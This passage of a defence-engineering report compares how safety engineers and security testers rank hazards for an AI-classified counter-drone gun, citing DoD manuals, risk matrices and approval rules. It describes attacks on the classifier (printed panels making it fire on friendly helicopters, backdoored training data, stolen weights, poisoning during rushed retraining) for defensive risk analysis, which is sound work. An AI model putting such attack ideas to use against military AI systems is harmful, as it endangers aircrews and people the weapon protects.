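Most recent work on learned components uses STPA. *RL-STPA* adapts the five steps to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *UniSTPA* (2025) does the same for driving systems in which a single model turns sensor data into driving decisions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes using language models to help, because STPA takes a lot of work and expert time. These adaptations mainly concern safety, so a weapon program would have to add attackers to the analysis.

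Two papers on medical devices deal with attacks directly. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that earlier studies of STPA tools had not focused on the security of these devices. *SAMD* (2026) presents a tool for finding ways to feed such devices false data. It combines records from vulnerability databases with language models and knowledge of medicine and adversarial attacks to list possible attack paths. A similar tool could suggest ways to alter pictures between the gun's camera and its classifier. Public databases would help less with weaknesses in a classifier that only one army uses.

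The 2025 medical paper also mentions DeepSTPA, a version of STPA for failures across the whole life of a learned component, but leaves such failures outside its scope. They matter for the gun because a backdoor enters during training. To find it with STPA, the engineer would have to extend the control structure to include the people who label pictures, approve training data and release new versions. One unsafe control action would be approving a release when nobody can account for changes to the training labels. The corresponding requirement would be to block the release until someone has checked those changes.

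## Why safety engineers and security testers rank the same hazard differently

Staff on a weapon program may disagree about what to fix first even when they record accidental and deliberate causes together, in large part because safety engineers and security testers use different scales. Under MIL-STD-882E, safety engineers rate a hazard by how badly a mishap could hurt people and how often it will happen. US security testers usually rate it by how much an attack would set back a military mission and how easily an attacker could carry it out.

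### How US security testers rate an attack

The current rules for security testing during development are in Manual 5000.103, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect on 25 February 2026. Each program's cyber working group has to carry out a *mission-based cyber risk assessment*, which identifies and prioritises risks to military missions from cyber events. The group repeats it as the design and the threats change, using at least seven inputs:

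1. the latest design details and a criticality analysis, which picks out the functions that matter most to the mission or to safety
2. current intelligence on the adversary's capability, opportunity and intent
3. a description of the attack surface, meaning the points an attacker could reach
4. known vulnerabilities
5. earlier risk assessments and test results
6. the plan for responding to incidents
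7. the missions and scenarios chosen for the assessment

The group then traces attack paths, assesses the risk of faults and exploits, and runs a wargame with attackers, defenders, operators and design engineers. Its report describes attack scenarios, ranks potential vulnerabilities by priority, and recommends fixes and tests.

The manual's examples of what to consider for AI include poisoned training data and model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model. Printed panels on a helicopter fit only under "other attacks", and a strict reader could doubt that they count as a cyber event. The tester might therefore never list the altered marking.

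The manual contains no rating scale, so programs use the one that comes with whichever method they choose. The manual's example of a method is the cyber table top, an exercise in which one team plans a realistic mission and an opposing team proposes attacks on it. According to the Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), the mission team's lead then scores each attack's effect on the mission from 1 to 5, and the opposing team's lead scores the attack's likelihood from 1 to 5. A larger group reviews both scores and plots the attack on a five-by-five matrix.

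The guide's example scale for mission impact looks like this, slightly shortened:

| Impact | Ability to do the mission | Loss of function | Data lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | Severe or total | Classified | Over 2.5 hours |
| 4 | None to partial | Major | Controlled unclassified, or new technology | 1 to 2.5 hours |
| 3 | Partial | Partial | Controlled unclassified | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
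| 2 | Partial to full | Marginal | Public | 5 to 30 minutes |
| 1 | Full | None | None | Under 5 minutes |

The example has no column for deaths or injuries. The department lists loss of life among the consequences testing should focus on, and programs may add columns. But a program that copied the example unchanged would score the shooting down of a helicopter only by how much it disrupted the mission.

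The likelihood score usually combines the cost of an attack with its chance of success. The Department of War warns that the score does not measure the adversary's intent or the probability of an attack, although intelligence experts can adjust it for the threat if the program has their support. The score is therefore closer to the feasibility ratings carmakers use than to a probability level in MIL-STD-882E.

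The Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022) describes a second official scheme, which rates whole systems. A program combines the type of mission, the adversary's tier, the system's dependence on computing and the impact of losing it into one risk category for the entire weapon. This category helps set the weapon's security requirements, but it can't be used to rank the gun's hazards.

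### Five items ranked both ways

Suppose the safety engineer rates each item by how likely it is to occur during one vehicle's life, and the security tester uses the example impact scale to rate its effect on one night's defence of an airbase. The figures and scores below are invented.

| Item | Safety engineer's rating | Rank | Tester's impact and likelihood | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving gun strikes a crew member in maintenance | 0.004; 1C, High | 1 | 2 and 2 | 5 |
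| Altered marking makes the gun fire on a friendly aircraft | 0.0025; 1C, High | 2 | 4 and 3 | 4 |
| Backdoor in the training data | 0.0002; 1D, Serious | 3 | 5 and 3 | 3 |
| Missed drone | No code | Not ranked | 5 and 5 | 1 |
| Stolen model weights | No code | Not ranked | 5 and 4 | 2 |

The safety engineer takes the maintenance figure from injury records for similar gun turrets. For the altered marking, the engineer uses the earlier attack path calculation, with a 5% chance of an attempt. For the backdoor, the engineer assumes a 2% chance that someone plants one, an average of 0.1 encounters per vehicle with an aircraft that displays the trigger, and a 10% chance that nothing stops the shot. The other two items get no code because the engineer treats a missed drone as a failure of effectiveness, and the theft injures nobody.

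The tester ranks the missed drone first because it defeats the purpose of the mission and an opponent can disguise its own drones cheaply. The tester gives theft of the weights an impact of 5 because they are classified, and each of the 200 vehicles carries a copy that could be stolen. A tabletop exercise doesn't cover maintenance accidents, so the tester instead scores an attack in which someone sends the gun a false command to turn. Another gun could take over from it within 20 minutes.

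Each item in the tester's order scores at least as high on both scales as the item below it, so the order doesn't depend on how the matrix combines the two scores. If the safety engineer's unranked items go at the bottom, nine of the ten pairs of items are reversed between the two lists. Real lists would probably agree more often.

To find out what causes a swap, the engineer can change one assumption and see whether the safety order reverses:

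| Pair | Change to the safety analysis | Result | Cause of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed drone and each of the three coded items | Count missed drones as mishaps | The missed drone rises to 0.02 and comes first | Which losses count |
| Stolen weights and each of the three coded items | Count lost secrecy as a harm | The theft can at least get a rating | Which losses count |
| Maintenance strike and altered marking | Assume an attack will happen | The marking rises to 0.05 | Frequency against ease of attack |
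| Maintenance strike and backdoor | Assume someone has planted a backdoor | The backdoor rises to 0.01 | Frequency against ease of attack |
| Altered marking and backdoor | Rate the loss of all the guns, not one wrong shot | The backdoor comes first | One vehicle against a whole mission |

The figure of 0.02 for missed drones comes from assuming that each gun faces 100 hostile drones in its life, that it misses one in 1,000, and that one miss in five kills somebody. This is high enough for a code of 1B even if no opponent disguises a drone.

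### Which losses count

Six of the nine swaps in rank occur because safety engineers and security testers define a loss differently, so more data about the classifier would not settle them. The two professions could agree on every number in the missed-drone calculation, and one could still rank that hazard first while the other left it off its list.

The tester's definition can also give the same theft different impact scores. On the example scale, stealing the weights would score 5 if the army marked them as classified but 3 if it marked them as controlled unclassified information, even though an opponent could use the stolen copy to design disguises equally well in either case.

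### Frequency against ease of attack

The safety engineer ranks the maintenance strike first partly because it can happen without an opponent. The altered marking requires someone to attempt it, so the engineer multiplies its chance by 0.05. The tester's likelihood score does not include this factor.

In *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, Menon and Vidalis attribute the difference in rankings to how each field treats historical data. Safety engineers usually assume that software will keep failing in the same way, so they use past data to predict failures. The likelihood of a security breach changes with public knowledge of a weakness, the availability of patches and the time of day, so security staff may give old data less weight.

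The same two researchers question multiplying likelihood by consequence, because this treats the two as independent when a more damaging attack is also more attractive to an attacker. If the army began carrying generals in the helicopters, the severity category would stay at Catastrophic, but the chance of an attempted attack would probably rise. A safety engineer who updated only the severity would miss the change.

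Scoring by ease of attack also has a weakness, because the tester may score only the easy part. In a table top, the team lists ways of gaining access and the attacks that use them on separate sheets, and it can choose whether to adjust an attack's likelihood for the difficulty of access. Without that adjustment, printed panels might score 5, since anyone with the design can print them. The score of 3 in the table accounts for the difficulty of getting near a friendly helicopter.

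### Average and worst cases

In MIL-STD-882E, the severity category reflects the harm a mishap could cause, but the probability level averages over quiet and busy periods. Security testers look for the worst conditions. The Department of War manual requires test plans to cover an adversary's "most likely and most dangerous courses of action", and the table top guide advises teams to consider testing the worst case when an attack has many variants. Lilienthal goes further and defines a cyber hazard as a state that will lead to a breach under worst-case operating conditions, regardless of how often those conditions occur.

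This difference alone could reverse the ranking of the maintenance strike and the altered marking. The safety engineer assumes that operators fail to stop one wrong shot in ten during an attack. If the tester plans for a night when exhausted operators miss one in five, the estimate for the attack path doubles to 0.005, above the 0.004 for the maintenance strike.

For accidents, the average across conditions is the better guide, because fog doesn't depend on whether the operators are tired. An opponent, however, might wait to attack until it is foggy and the operators are tired. But a tester who assumes the worst about the weather, the operators and the radar all at once can end up planning for a combination of conditions that no opponent could arrange.

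### One vehicle and a whole mission

The altered marking and the backdoor both have a likelihood of 3, so the tester's order depends only on impact. After a shoot-down caused by panels, the commander might stop using the guns for two hours while crews check every aircraft, which gives an impact score of 4. The backdoor is in the classifier on all 200 vehicles, so if the army has no clean release to install, the guns are out of use for days and the impact score is 5.

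The safety engineer's figures describe one vehicle, and they make the marking more than ten times as likely to kill a crew as the backdoor. Even if both attacks are assumed to happen, the marking (0.05) still ranks above the backdoor (0.01). The engineer has to consider what happens to the other 199 guns.

Rating by mission also has a drawback, because the score depends on the scenario. In a peacetime exercise, a shot at an air ambulance might score 1 on the example scale, since silencing the guns for a week would delay nothing important. The maintenance strike comes last on the tester's list because another gun can take over, even though a figure of 0.004 per vehicle implies an average of 0.8 deaths over the life of the fleet.

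### What each side may know

The safety engineer's ranking also depends on intelligence that the engineer may never see. If the chance of an attempt with panels rose from 0.05 to above 0.08, the altered marking would rank above the maintenance strike. A classified report could justify that increase, and a tester who had read it might be unable to explain the new ranking to a colleague without clearance.

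Testers often lack good intelligence as well. The Department of War guide says that intelligence staff can provide only limited information, and that general briefings may not be relevant to the weapon. A team without enough threat information may assume a highly capable opponent with a state's resources, basic knowledge of the system and access to its supply chain. That assumption makes attacks using either the panels or the backdoor look easier. A safety engineer without the same information has no default opponent to assume and may leave the attack out of the analysis.

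Detailed findings from a tabletop exercise are usually classified, and some participants have clearances but no access to the classified networks or rooms needed to read them. A hazard log might therefore contain a fix with no explanation of the attack that prompted it.

The Joint Staff scheme's five adversary tiers draw on unclassified government advisories about particular countries, so a program can write an unclassified threat summary before the formal threat report is ready. A safety engineer could use the tiers to judge what an adversary can do, but not whether it will attack the gun.

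### When the matrix creates the disagreement

Some disagreements come from the rating scales themselves. The Remote band, for example, spans a factor of 1,000 in probability. Suppose that better checks on the training data cut the chance of a backdoor mishap from 0.0002 to 0.000002. The tester might lower the likelihood from 3 to 1, while the safety engineer's code would stay at 1D because both probabilities are Remote. The two would seem to disagree about whether the fix had worked, although both accepted the same evidence.

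Two engineers can also report different risk levels when their probability estimates are close but fall on either side of a band's edge. If one estimates the chance of a Catastrophic mishap at 0.0009 and the other at 0.0011, the first reports a Serious risk and the second a High risk.

A matrix can even put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose that one fault has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100,000 of damage, and another has a 9 in 10,000 chance of causing $9 million. (Both are invented.)

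| | Code | Risk level | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, commoner fault | 3B | Serious | $1,000 |
| Larger, rarer fault | 2D | Medium | $8,100 |

The second fault costs eight times as much on average and gets the lower rating.

Ordinal scales, which rank categories without fixing the distance between them, have drawn this criticism for years. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) traces the campaign against risk matrices to Anthony Cox, who showed that they can perform worse than random choice. They are most prone to this when severe events are rare and minor ones are common, as with injuries on most machines.

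Oil companies have the same trouble with risk matrices. An article in the oil-industry journal JPT describes a search that narrowed 527 papers on risk matrices to 30 that recommended them as best practice and showed one in use. Known faults of the matrices include range compression, which gives very different risks the same rating, and centring bias, which is raters' tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. If centring bias led a tester to score most attacks 3, the resulting list could be hard to use.

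According to the article, some flaws of risk matrices can be corrected, but others are harder to fix. Splitting Remote into three narrower bands would show most of the improvement in the backdoor example, if the service approved the change. A defender of matrices can also fairly reply that an official with hundreds of hazards needs some way to sort them, and that a program can print the estimate beside the code. Neither splitting the band nor printing the estimate would help with the missed drone or the stolen weights, because they have no code to refine.

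### "Reasonably practicable" and risk appetite

Even if safety engineers and security testers rated a risk identically, they might disagree about whether to reduce it. Menon and Vidalis describe this contrast in the UK, where safety law requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". An engineer therefore has to adopt a further measure unless its cost is out of proportion to the benefit. Operators of essential services have to take cybersecurity measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", but within the law they decide how much to do based on their own appetite for risk. Menon and Vidalis also state that cyber rules don't explicitly require proportionality, which is hard to reconcile with that wording.

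If a $200 locking pin would stop the gun from turning during maintenance, the British safety rule would probably require the army to fit it, even if the risk were already small. A security manager who judged the risk of the weights being stolen to be within the level the organisation accepts could leave it alone, even if a cheap fix existed. Cheap improvements therefore take priority under the safety rule, while the security rule allows a threshold below which nobody has to act.

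MIL-STD-882E requires US weapon programs to reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow. This is closer to the British safety rule than to risk appetite, though the word "acceptable" gives the official more discretion than British law would.

### Evidence from practitioners

Asplund and colleagues provide a real case in which the two professions rated the same designs in opposite ways. It is the ship whose crew could switch the engines to a more efficient mode that wore them out. The two sides compared three options:

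| Option | Security: probability and impact | Safety: probability and impact |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the mode open to anyone | High and high | Low and low |
| Require a password | Low and low | High and high |
| Lock the room | Medium and medium | Low and low |

The first two rows are completely reversed, but the two groups of engineers rated different events. Security staff worried that an intruder would trigger the mode, while safety staff worried that the crew would be unable to trigger it. The case therefore supports the explanation that rankings differ because the groups count different losses. It is weak evidence of how often such reversals occur, because Asplund and colleagues disguised the details, simplified the comparison and chose an example that users had found interesting.

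Evidence about how testers think is less direct. Lilienthal cites 2019 research by Gutzwiller, Ferguson-Walter and Fugate that found biases among people who attack networks to test them, and expects the same biases in other security testers. One of these biases is the framing effect, in which people draw different conclusions from the same information when it is presented differently. This could affect the gun's hazard log, where "wrong label" and "adversarial attack" may describe the same shot. But Lilienthal uses the biases to explain why investigators stop at human error, and does not measure their effect on hazard rankings.

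Neither source had safety engineers and security testers independently rank the same weapon's hazards, so the five causes rest on the official scales and an invented example, not on data from weapon programs. Secrecy would make such a study hard to publish, but a program could run one internally by having both groups rank the same list of hazards before a tabletop exercise. It could then give them the same definition of loss, and later the same threat report, and have them rerank the list after each to record which pairs of hazards changed order.

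## When a safety measure weakens security, or the reverse

A mitigation for one hazard in the log can make another hazard worse. In their study of a bank's revolving door, Pereira and colleagues found that the safety team wanted a guard to unlock the door in an emergency, while the security team wanted it to stay locked. They suggest resolving such conflicts either by changing the system or by limiting where or when the requirements apply so that both can be met. For the door, they took the second approach, blocking the entry lane and controlling the exit lane.

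The counter-drone gun has at least four conflicts of this kind, and none of them divides as neatly into two lanes.

### Resistance to attack and ordinary accuracy

*Adversarial training* is a common way to harden a classifier. During training, software alters pictures so that the model misclassifies them, then trains the model on the altered pictures with their correct labels. Afterwards, the model often makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) cites one explanation from earlier research. Some features help a model classify ordinary pictures but are easy for an attacker to disturb, so a model that stops relying on them becomes more resistant to attack but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

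Suppose hardening cuts the success rate of printed panels from 0.5 to 0.2 but makes ordinary wrong-target errors 2.5 times as common (both figures are invented). With no attacker, the expected number of mishaps per vehicle rises from 0.0005 to:

1,000 × 2.5/100,000 × 1/20 = 0.00125

That alone moves the risk assessment code from 1D (Serious) to 1C (High), so an engineer who left attacks out of the analysis would reject the hardened classifier.

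Adding the attack path, a × s × p, reverses the result. With the earlier invented values of 0.05 for the chance of an attempt and 0.1 for the chance that nothing stops the shot, the totals are:

Original: 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.003

Hardened: 0.00125 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00225

Hardening adds 0.00075 ordinary mishaps and prevents 0.03 × a deliberate ones, so the two designs break even when a is 0.025.

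| Chance of an attempt (a) | Original classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005; 1D, Serious | 0.00125; 1C, High |
| 0.01 | 0.001; 1C, High | 0.00145; 1C, High |
| 0.025 | 0.00175; 1C, High | 0.00175; 1C, High |
| 0.05 | 0.003; 1C, High | 0.00225; 1C, High |
| 0.3 | 0.0155; 1B, High | 0.00725; 1C, High |

The hardened classifier never gets a lower risk level than the original, even in the last row, where it more than halves the expected number of mishaps.

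The case for hardening may be stronger for missed drones. If hardening had the same effect on them, ordinary misses would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2.5 in 1,000, and disguises would work 20% of the time instead of 50%. Hardening would then reduce total misses if more than about one drone in 200 carried a disguise.

### Measured accuracy costs

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened image classifiers with ordinary ones. Where an ordinary model with an identical architecture was available, hardening lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the image collection and the type of attack the model was hardened against. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average loss was 8.5 points.

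Those losses multiply the error rate by roughly 1.5 to 3, so the invented factor of 2.5 is plausible. But the rates in these tests are thousands of times higher than the gun's error rate of one in 100,000, and the same ratio may not hold for such rare errors.

The gap between the average hardened model and the best ordinary model on ImageNet narrowed from 25 points in 2019 to just under 14 in 2024, the latest year that Bunzel covers.

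More recent gains in resisting faint changes to the whole picture have been small. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that altering borderline training pictures less strongly barely affected resistance to attack and could improve accuracy on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, their method was 82.8% accurate on ordinary pictures and 51.7% accurate under attack, compared with 82.3% and 50.8% for a 2025 method.

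Results against printed patches are more encouraging. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained detectors on a mixture of small patches and faint changes to the whole picture. They then tested how well the detectors found people, using a score out of 100:

| Detector | Ordinary pictures | Under patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2 | 37.3 |
| Hardened | 95.4 | 77.6 |

On a second set of ordinary pictures, the hardened detector scored 92.5, higher than the standard detector's 86.4. Li and colleagues consider it an open question whether resistance to physical attacks has to reduce accuracy.

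Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, hardened a detector that finds cars from above. They used fewer than 1,000 training pictures, blacking out the backgrounds and pasting random patches onto the cars. The detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on ordinary pictures, and under attack it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defenses. Tests with printed patches confirmed the improvement. An earlier hardened detector that they cite had lost 36% of its score on ordinary pictures.

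Newer methods have therefore narrowed the gap considerably for patches but only slightly for faint changes. Both patch studies tested attacks that hide an object, which in the gun's case would mean missing a drone. Neither measured how often a hardened model would mistake a helicopter for a drone.

Filtering the picture before it reaches the model can also cause ordinary errors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a filter that removed printed patches but often mistook people for patches, so the detector made wrong predictions. On the gun, a similar filter might remove part of a helicopter from the picture.

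The most promising compromise for the gun is probably to harden the classifier against patches and add a protection outside it. If a is 0.05, the radar check that blocks 99 out of 100 wrong shots would reduce the total to 0.00003 for the original classifier and 0.0000225 for the hardened one. Both would be coded 1D, so the program could choose the hardened classifier without getting a worse code.

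In *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, Menon and Vidalis recommend, as a general approach, that when a team favors safety over security or the reverse, it add another layer of protection to cover the weakness this leaves in the other. They proposed a case study to develop the idea but had not yet carried it out.

### A safe state that an opponent can trigger

Safety engineers often design a machine to enter a safe state when something looks wrong, which for the gun would usually mean holding fire. An opponent could trigger the proposed interlocks without deceiving the classifier, either by copying a friendly identification signal or by hanging a radar reflector on a drone to make it look too large.

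A gun that holds fire more readily takes fewer wrong shots, which can improve its risk assessment code under MIL-STD-882E. It also lets more drones through, but this may not worsen the code or appear in the hazard log, because it is doubtful whether missed drones count as mishaps under the standard.

The choice of fallback can change what an attack achieves. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding* (Bello, Comert and colleagues, 2026) simulated self-driving cars that relied on radio messages from traffic lights. An attacker sent 1,000 junk packets a second, while each car's receiver could process only 600. Cars that kept driving without the messages ran red lights 1.7 times as often as without the attack. Cars that made a controlled stop showed no significant increase, but had to wait at the junction until the messages returned.

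Stopping was safer at the junction, but an opponent may want a gun to stop working. The simulation also shows that a fallback can operate without an attacker. As the share of connected cars rose from 10% to 90%, crowding on the radio channel cut message delivery from 61% to 26%. A program should therefore measure how often fog, clutter or its own radios would make the gun hold fire.

Security staff can cause a similar problem. Menon and Vidalis say that staff may respond to an attack by switching a system off and restoring a backup. This can defeat *graceful degradation*, which means losing functions gradually instead of all at once.

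Graceful degradation would be a compromise for the gun. When its sensors disagree, the gun could stop preparing shots automatically but let an operator fire after studying a large, unlabelled picture. If operators could stop 30 of 40 drones this way (again, invented figures), triggering the fallback would let 10 through instead of all 40. The army could also limit the complete hold to exercises and use the manual mode in combat. Testers would need to try the manual mode against panels as well, because the operator would be the main protection against a wrong shot.

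### A fixed model and a quick repair

Safety evidence applies to the version of the classifier that testers examined. Menon and Vidalis explain that engineers have to revalidate a safety-critical system after installing a patch, and more thoroughly if the system is more critical. But frequent patching is routine for security staff. Development tools cause a similar conflict, since safety engineers want to change them as little as possible, while attackers benefit if nobody updates them for years.

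Retesting a classifier can take a long time, because each retrained version needs its own test on about 300,000 pictures.

An update that changes only a few of a model's parameters can still have a large effect, so its small size does not justify a small retest. In their work on sparse fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues hardened models by changing only about 5% of their parameters. When they set the most important 5% of one hardened model's parameters to zero, its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 85% to 30%.

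Waiting for the tests can be dangerous too. Suppose a full retest takes a month, and opponents have begun using panels so often that each vehicle faces an average of 0.01 attempts a month. Keeping the old classifier for that month adds:

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005 mishaps per vehicle

That equals the number expected from ordinary errors over the vehicle's life. If nobody is using panels, waiting does almost no harm, and releasing an untested classifier would be hard to justify.

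A rushed repair can also create a security weakness. An opponent might use panels to provoke an emergency retraining, then slip altered pictures into the new training data while staff are too busy to check each picture's source.

Keeping the model fixed forever would be unsafe even without opponents. The National Academies' 2025 report on machine learning says that systems in open environments must keep adapting to new kinds of objects. The gun's classifier would eventually need to learn to recognize new types of helicopters and drones.

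For an urgent repair, the army could leave the classifier unchanged and add a short rule in ordinary code. For example, the gun could require an operator to approve every shot while panels were in use. Reviewers could read and test the whole rule quickly, and the program could retrain the classifier at its normal pace. If emergency rules can only block shots or require approval, a mistake in one is unlikely to cause a wrong shot, though it may let drones through. The program could decide in advance which rules it may add this way and which tests each one needs.

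### Isolation and monitoring

Keeping a gun off networks prevents an opponent from reaching it through one, and also helps safety engineers define what they have to analyse. Gleirscher and colleagues describe a technical report for industrial control systems, IEC TR 63069, which advises drawing a security perimeter and doing the safety analysis inside it.

Isolation can also make an intruder harder to notice. Menon and Vidalis point out that most accidents are obvious at once, while a security breach can continue unseen. Security staff therefore want continuous monitoring, but a connection for monitoring the gun could also let an attacker in.

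Responding to a fault safely can make a new attack possible. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a simulated chemical plant with working control software, using a planning program to search for sequences of attacks, faults and safety responses. The program found a sequence in which an attack caused a fault, the safety response to that fault made a second attack possible, and the second attack led to a critical failure. A model containing only attacks and faults could not reach that failure. The researchers confirmed each step on their test system. They assumed that the attacker already had access to the office network and used only known weaknesses.

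Diagnostic connections and maintenance modes are two of the temporary changes of concern. An opponent might cause a fault in the gun's turning motor so that a technician plugs in a laptop. If the opponent has already infected the laptop, the laptop could then alter the stored classifier.

A one-way link is a useful compromise because its hardware can send records out of the gun but cannot carry anything in. The gun could report how often it applies each label and how often its camera and radar disagree. Technicians would still need a port for repairs, but a physical switch could disconnect the firing circuit whenever the port is open. The gun could check the classifier's digital signature before reconnecting the circuit. The link can't deliver urgent updates, so somebody would have to carry them to each vehicle.

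After an attack, security staff may want to isolate a gun and take it away for analysis, but Menon and Vidalis warn that removing one part of a larger system is not always safe. An army could first move another gun into position to cover the same area.

### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures protect against both accidents and attacks. Nigam and colleagues give the example of message authentication codes, which let a receiver detect both deliberate changes to a message and accidental corruption, so designers do not need a separate error check. On the gun, the codes could protect the link between the camera and the computer, but they would not help against panels.

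An independent sensor of a different kind, such as the radar, can catch a wrong label whatever caused it. But it also adds another supplier and more parts for an opponent to tamper with. Nigam and colleagues note that attackers can target safety mechanisms themselves.

The radar check probably protects helicopters better than it protects the airbase. It is difficult to make a helicopter look as small as a drone, but a cheap reflector can make a drone look larger. The check should therefore trigger the manual mode rather than a complete hold.

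A limit on where the gun may point doesn't depend on recognising the target. While a vehicle is defending an airbase from a fixed position, its crew could fit a mechanical stop that keeps the barrel away from the helicopters' approach path. If 60% of friendly aircraft used that path (an invented figure), the stop would reduce ordinary mishaps from 0.0005 to 0.0002 per vehicle.

The benefit against an attack depends on which helicopter the opponent marks. If the opponent can choose one that flies elsewhere, the attack path's contribution stays at 0.0025, and the total falls only from 0.003 to 0.0027. Drones could also use the protected flight path, so the army would need a second gun that can cover it from a safer angle. A software limit would be easier to move than a mechanical stop when the flight paths changed, but an intruder could move it too. To move a mechanical stop, the intruder would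 need tools and time alone with the gun.

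## Who decides, and how two rankings become one risk decision

A US weapon needs both safety and cybersecurity approval before troops use it. Different officials give the two approvals, based on different ratings. If a safety engineer and a security tester disagree about a hazard, the program has to decide whose rating determines which official signs.

### Who accepts a safety risk

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the instruction on engineering defense systems, the risk level determines who may accept a risk:

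| Risk level | Who accepts it | Formal concurrence from the user representative |
|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive (a service's senior acquisition official) or the defense acquisition executive | Required |
| Serious | An official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs | Required |
| Medium or Low | The program manager | Not required |

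The risk assessment code therefore determines which official decides. At 1D, the counter-drone gun's wrong-target hazard goes to the program executive officer level, and at 1C it goes to the acquisition executive. A program manager who wants to avoid the more senior official has a reason to prefer a probability estimate of 0.0009, which gives 1D, to one of 0.0011, which gives 1C.

The *user representative* is a command that speaks for the people exposed to the risk. The Department of Defense requires the representative to be a peer of the official who accepts the risk, so a junior officer cannot concur in a High risk. For a field trial, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment involved. For fielding, the standard relies on a designation through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. According to AFACPO, which tracks changes in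 Air Force acquisition policy, a new Joint Force Requirements Process replaced that system in January 2026. A program should therefore name the command in its safety plan rather than rely on the old definition.

The Army also certifies equipment before issuing it to troops. The documents that Werner (2025) lists for this step include a mishap risk acceptance or system safety risk assessment, and a separate safety confirmation from the Army's evaluators.

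### New titles for acquisition officials

The services have been replacing program executive officers with *portfolio acquisition executives*. The U.S. Air Force finished the change in all 17 of its portfolios on 4 July 2026, according to its *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) treats the two titles as synonyms in the Air Force's process model until the relevant policies change.

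The authority to accept Serious risks presumably passes to the new executives, because the 2020 instruction refers to a level as well as a title. The Defense Acquisition University's change log, which runs to April 2026, lists no later change to that instruction. The Air Force executives also decide whether most of their programs may enter the next stage of development, so the person who accepts a Serious risk may also want to keep the program on schedule.

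The answer is less clear in the Army, which has added a second layer of executives. Kienzle (2026), in *Portfolio Acquisition Fires Activates Three Capability Program Executives (CPEs)*, reports that the Army's portfolio organization for fires activated three capability program executives in February, including one for defensive fires, who would probably oversee the gun. Either that executive or the portfolio executive above could plausibly count as "program executive officer-level", so the program should get written confirmation of which one does before it needs the signature. The Navy is also reorganizing and announced three more portfolio organizations in May (U.S. Navy, *Navy Advances Acquisition Reform Strategy*, 2026).

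### What the weapon safety review boards do

Boards of specialists examine a weapon's safety evidence before the weapon reaches troops. The Army and Navy have one each, and the Air Force has separate boards for non-nuclear munitions and directed-energy weapons. The Army board would review the gun. If the Navy bought it too, the Army and Navy boards would have to review it together under the Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014).

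The program sends its safety data at least 45 days before a joint meeting, where it has about two hours to present its case. The boards sign one set of findings, which records any position that only one service holds. They review safety-critical software in firing and control systems, including the gun's classifier.

The boards generally advise, and acquisition officials accept the risk. According to the Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center's *Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board (WSESRB)*, the center, as a member of the Navy board, makes recommendations to a system commander or program executive. In the Air Force, however, the chief of safety must certify a new non-nuclear munition before it enters the inventory.

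### Who authorizes a system on cybersecurity grounds

An *authorizing official* decides whether a system's cybersecurity risk is low enough for it to operate. Under Instruction 8510.01 of July 2022, this official can authorize the system with or without conditions, allow it only for testing, or refuse authorization. The decision covers the whole system, whereas safety officials accept risks hazard by hazard. In September 2025 the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct as the successor to the underlying process, so programs need to check which procedure applies to them.

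Both chains can approve the gun without anyone considering printed panels on a helicopter. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's chief AI office, the MITRE Corporation and Johns Hopkins University, describes a similar gap. In its example, penetration testers look only for familiar software weaknesses, while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group notices that an adversarial patch could make the robot move dangerously.

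### Five rules for one hazard

Suppose the safety engineer thinks that only one vehicle in 1,000 will ever face an attempt with printed panels, and so rates the wrong-target hazard 1D, Serious. The security tester has seen the panels deceive the gun in half of the trial approaches and wants the hazard treated as High. Five rules would lead to different records:

| Rule | Record for the wrong-target hazard | Who accepts the risk |
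|---|---|---|
| Take the higher rating | High | Acquisition executive |
| Record two codes | 1D with no attack, 1B if attacked | Depends on which code the program designates |
| Give the tester a veto | No approval until the tester is satisfied | Nobody yet |
| Refer it to a joint board | An agreed code, or both positions with proposed limits on use | The official for the agreed code, or whoever must settle the dispute |
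| Use one assurance case | A code, with the argument and evidence behind it | The official for that code, once the reviewers accept the case |

**Taking the higher rating** is quick and ensures that a hazard missing from one side's list still gets a rating. But someone first has to convert the tester's scores for mission impact and likelihood into High, Serious, Medium or Low, and whoever writes the conversion table settles many disputes in advance. If the table is poorly designed, the theft of the model's weights could go to the acquisition executive as a High safety risk, even though it injures nobody.

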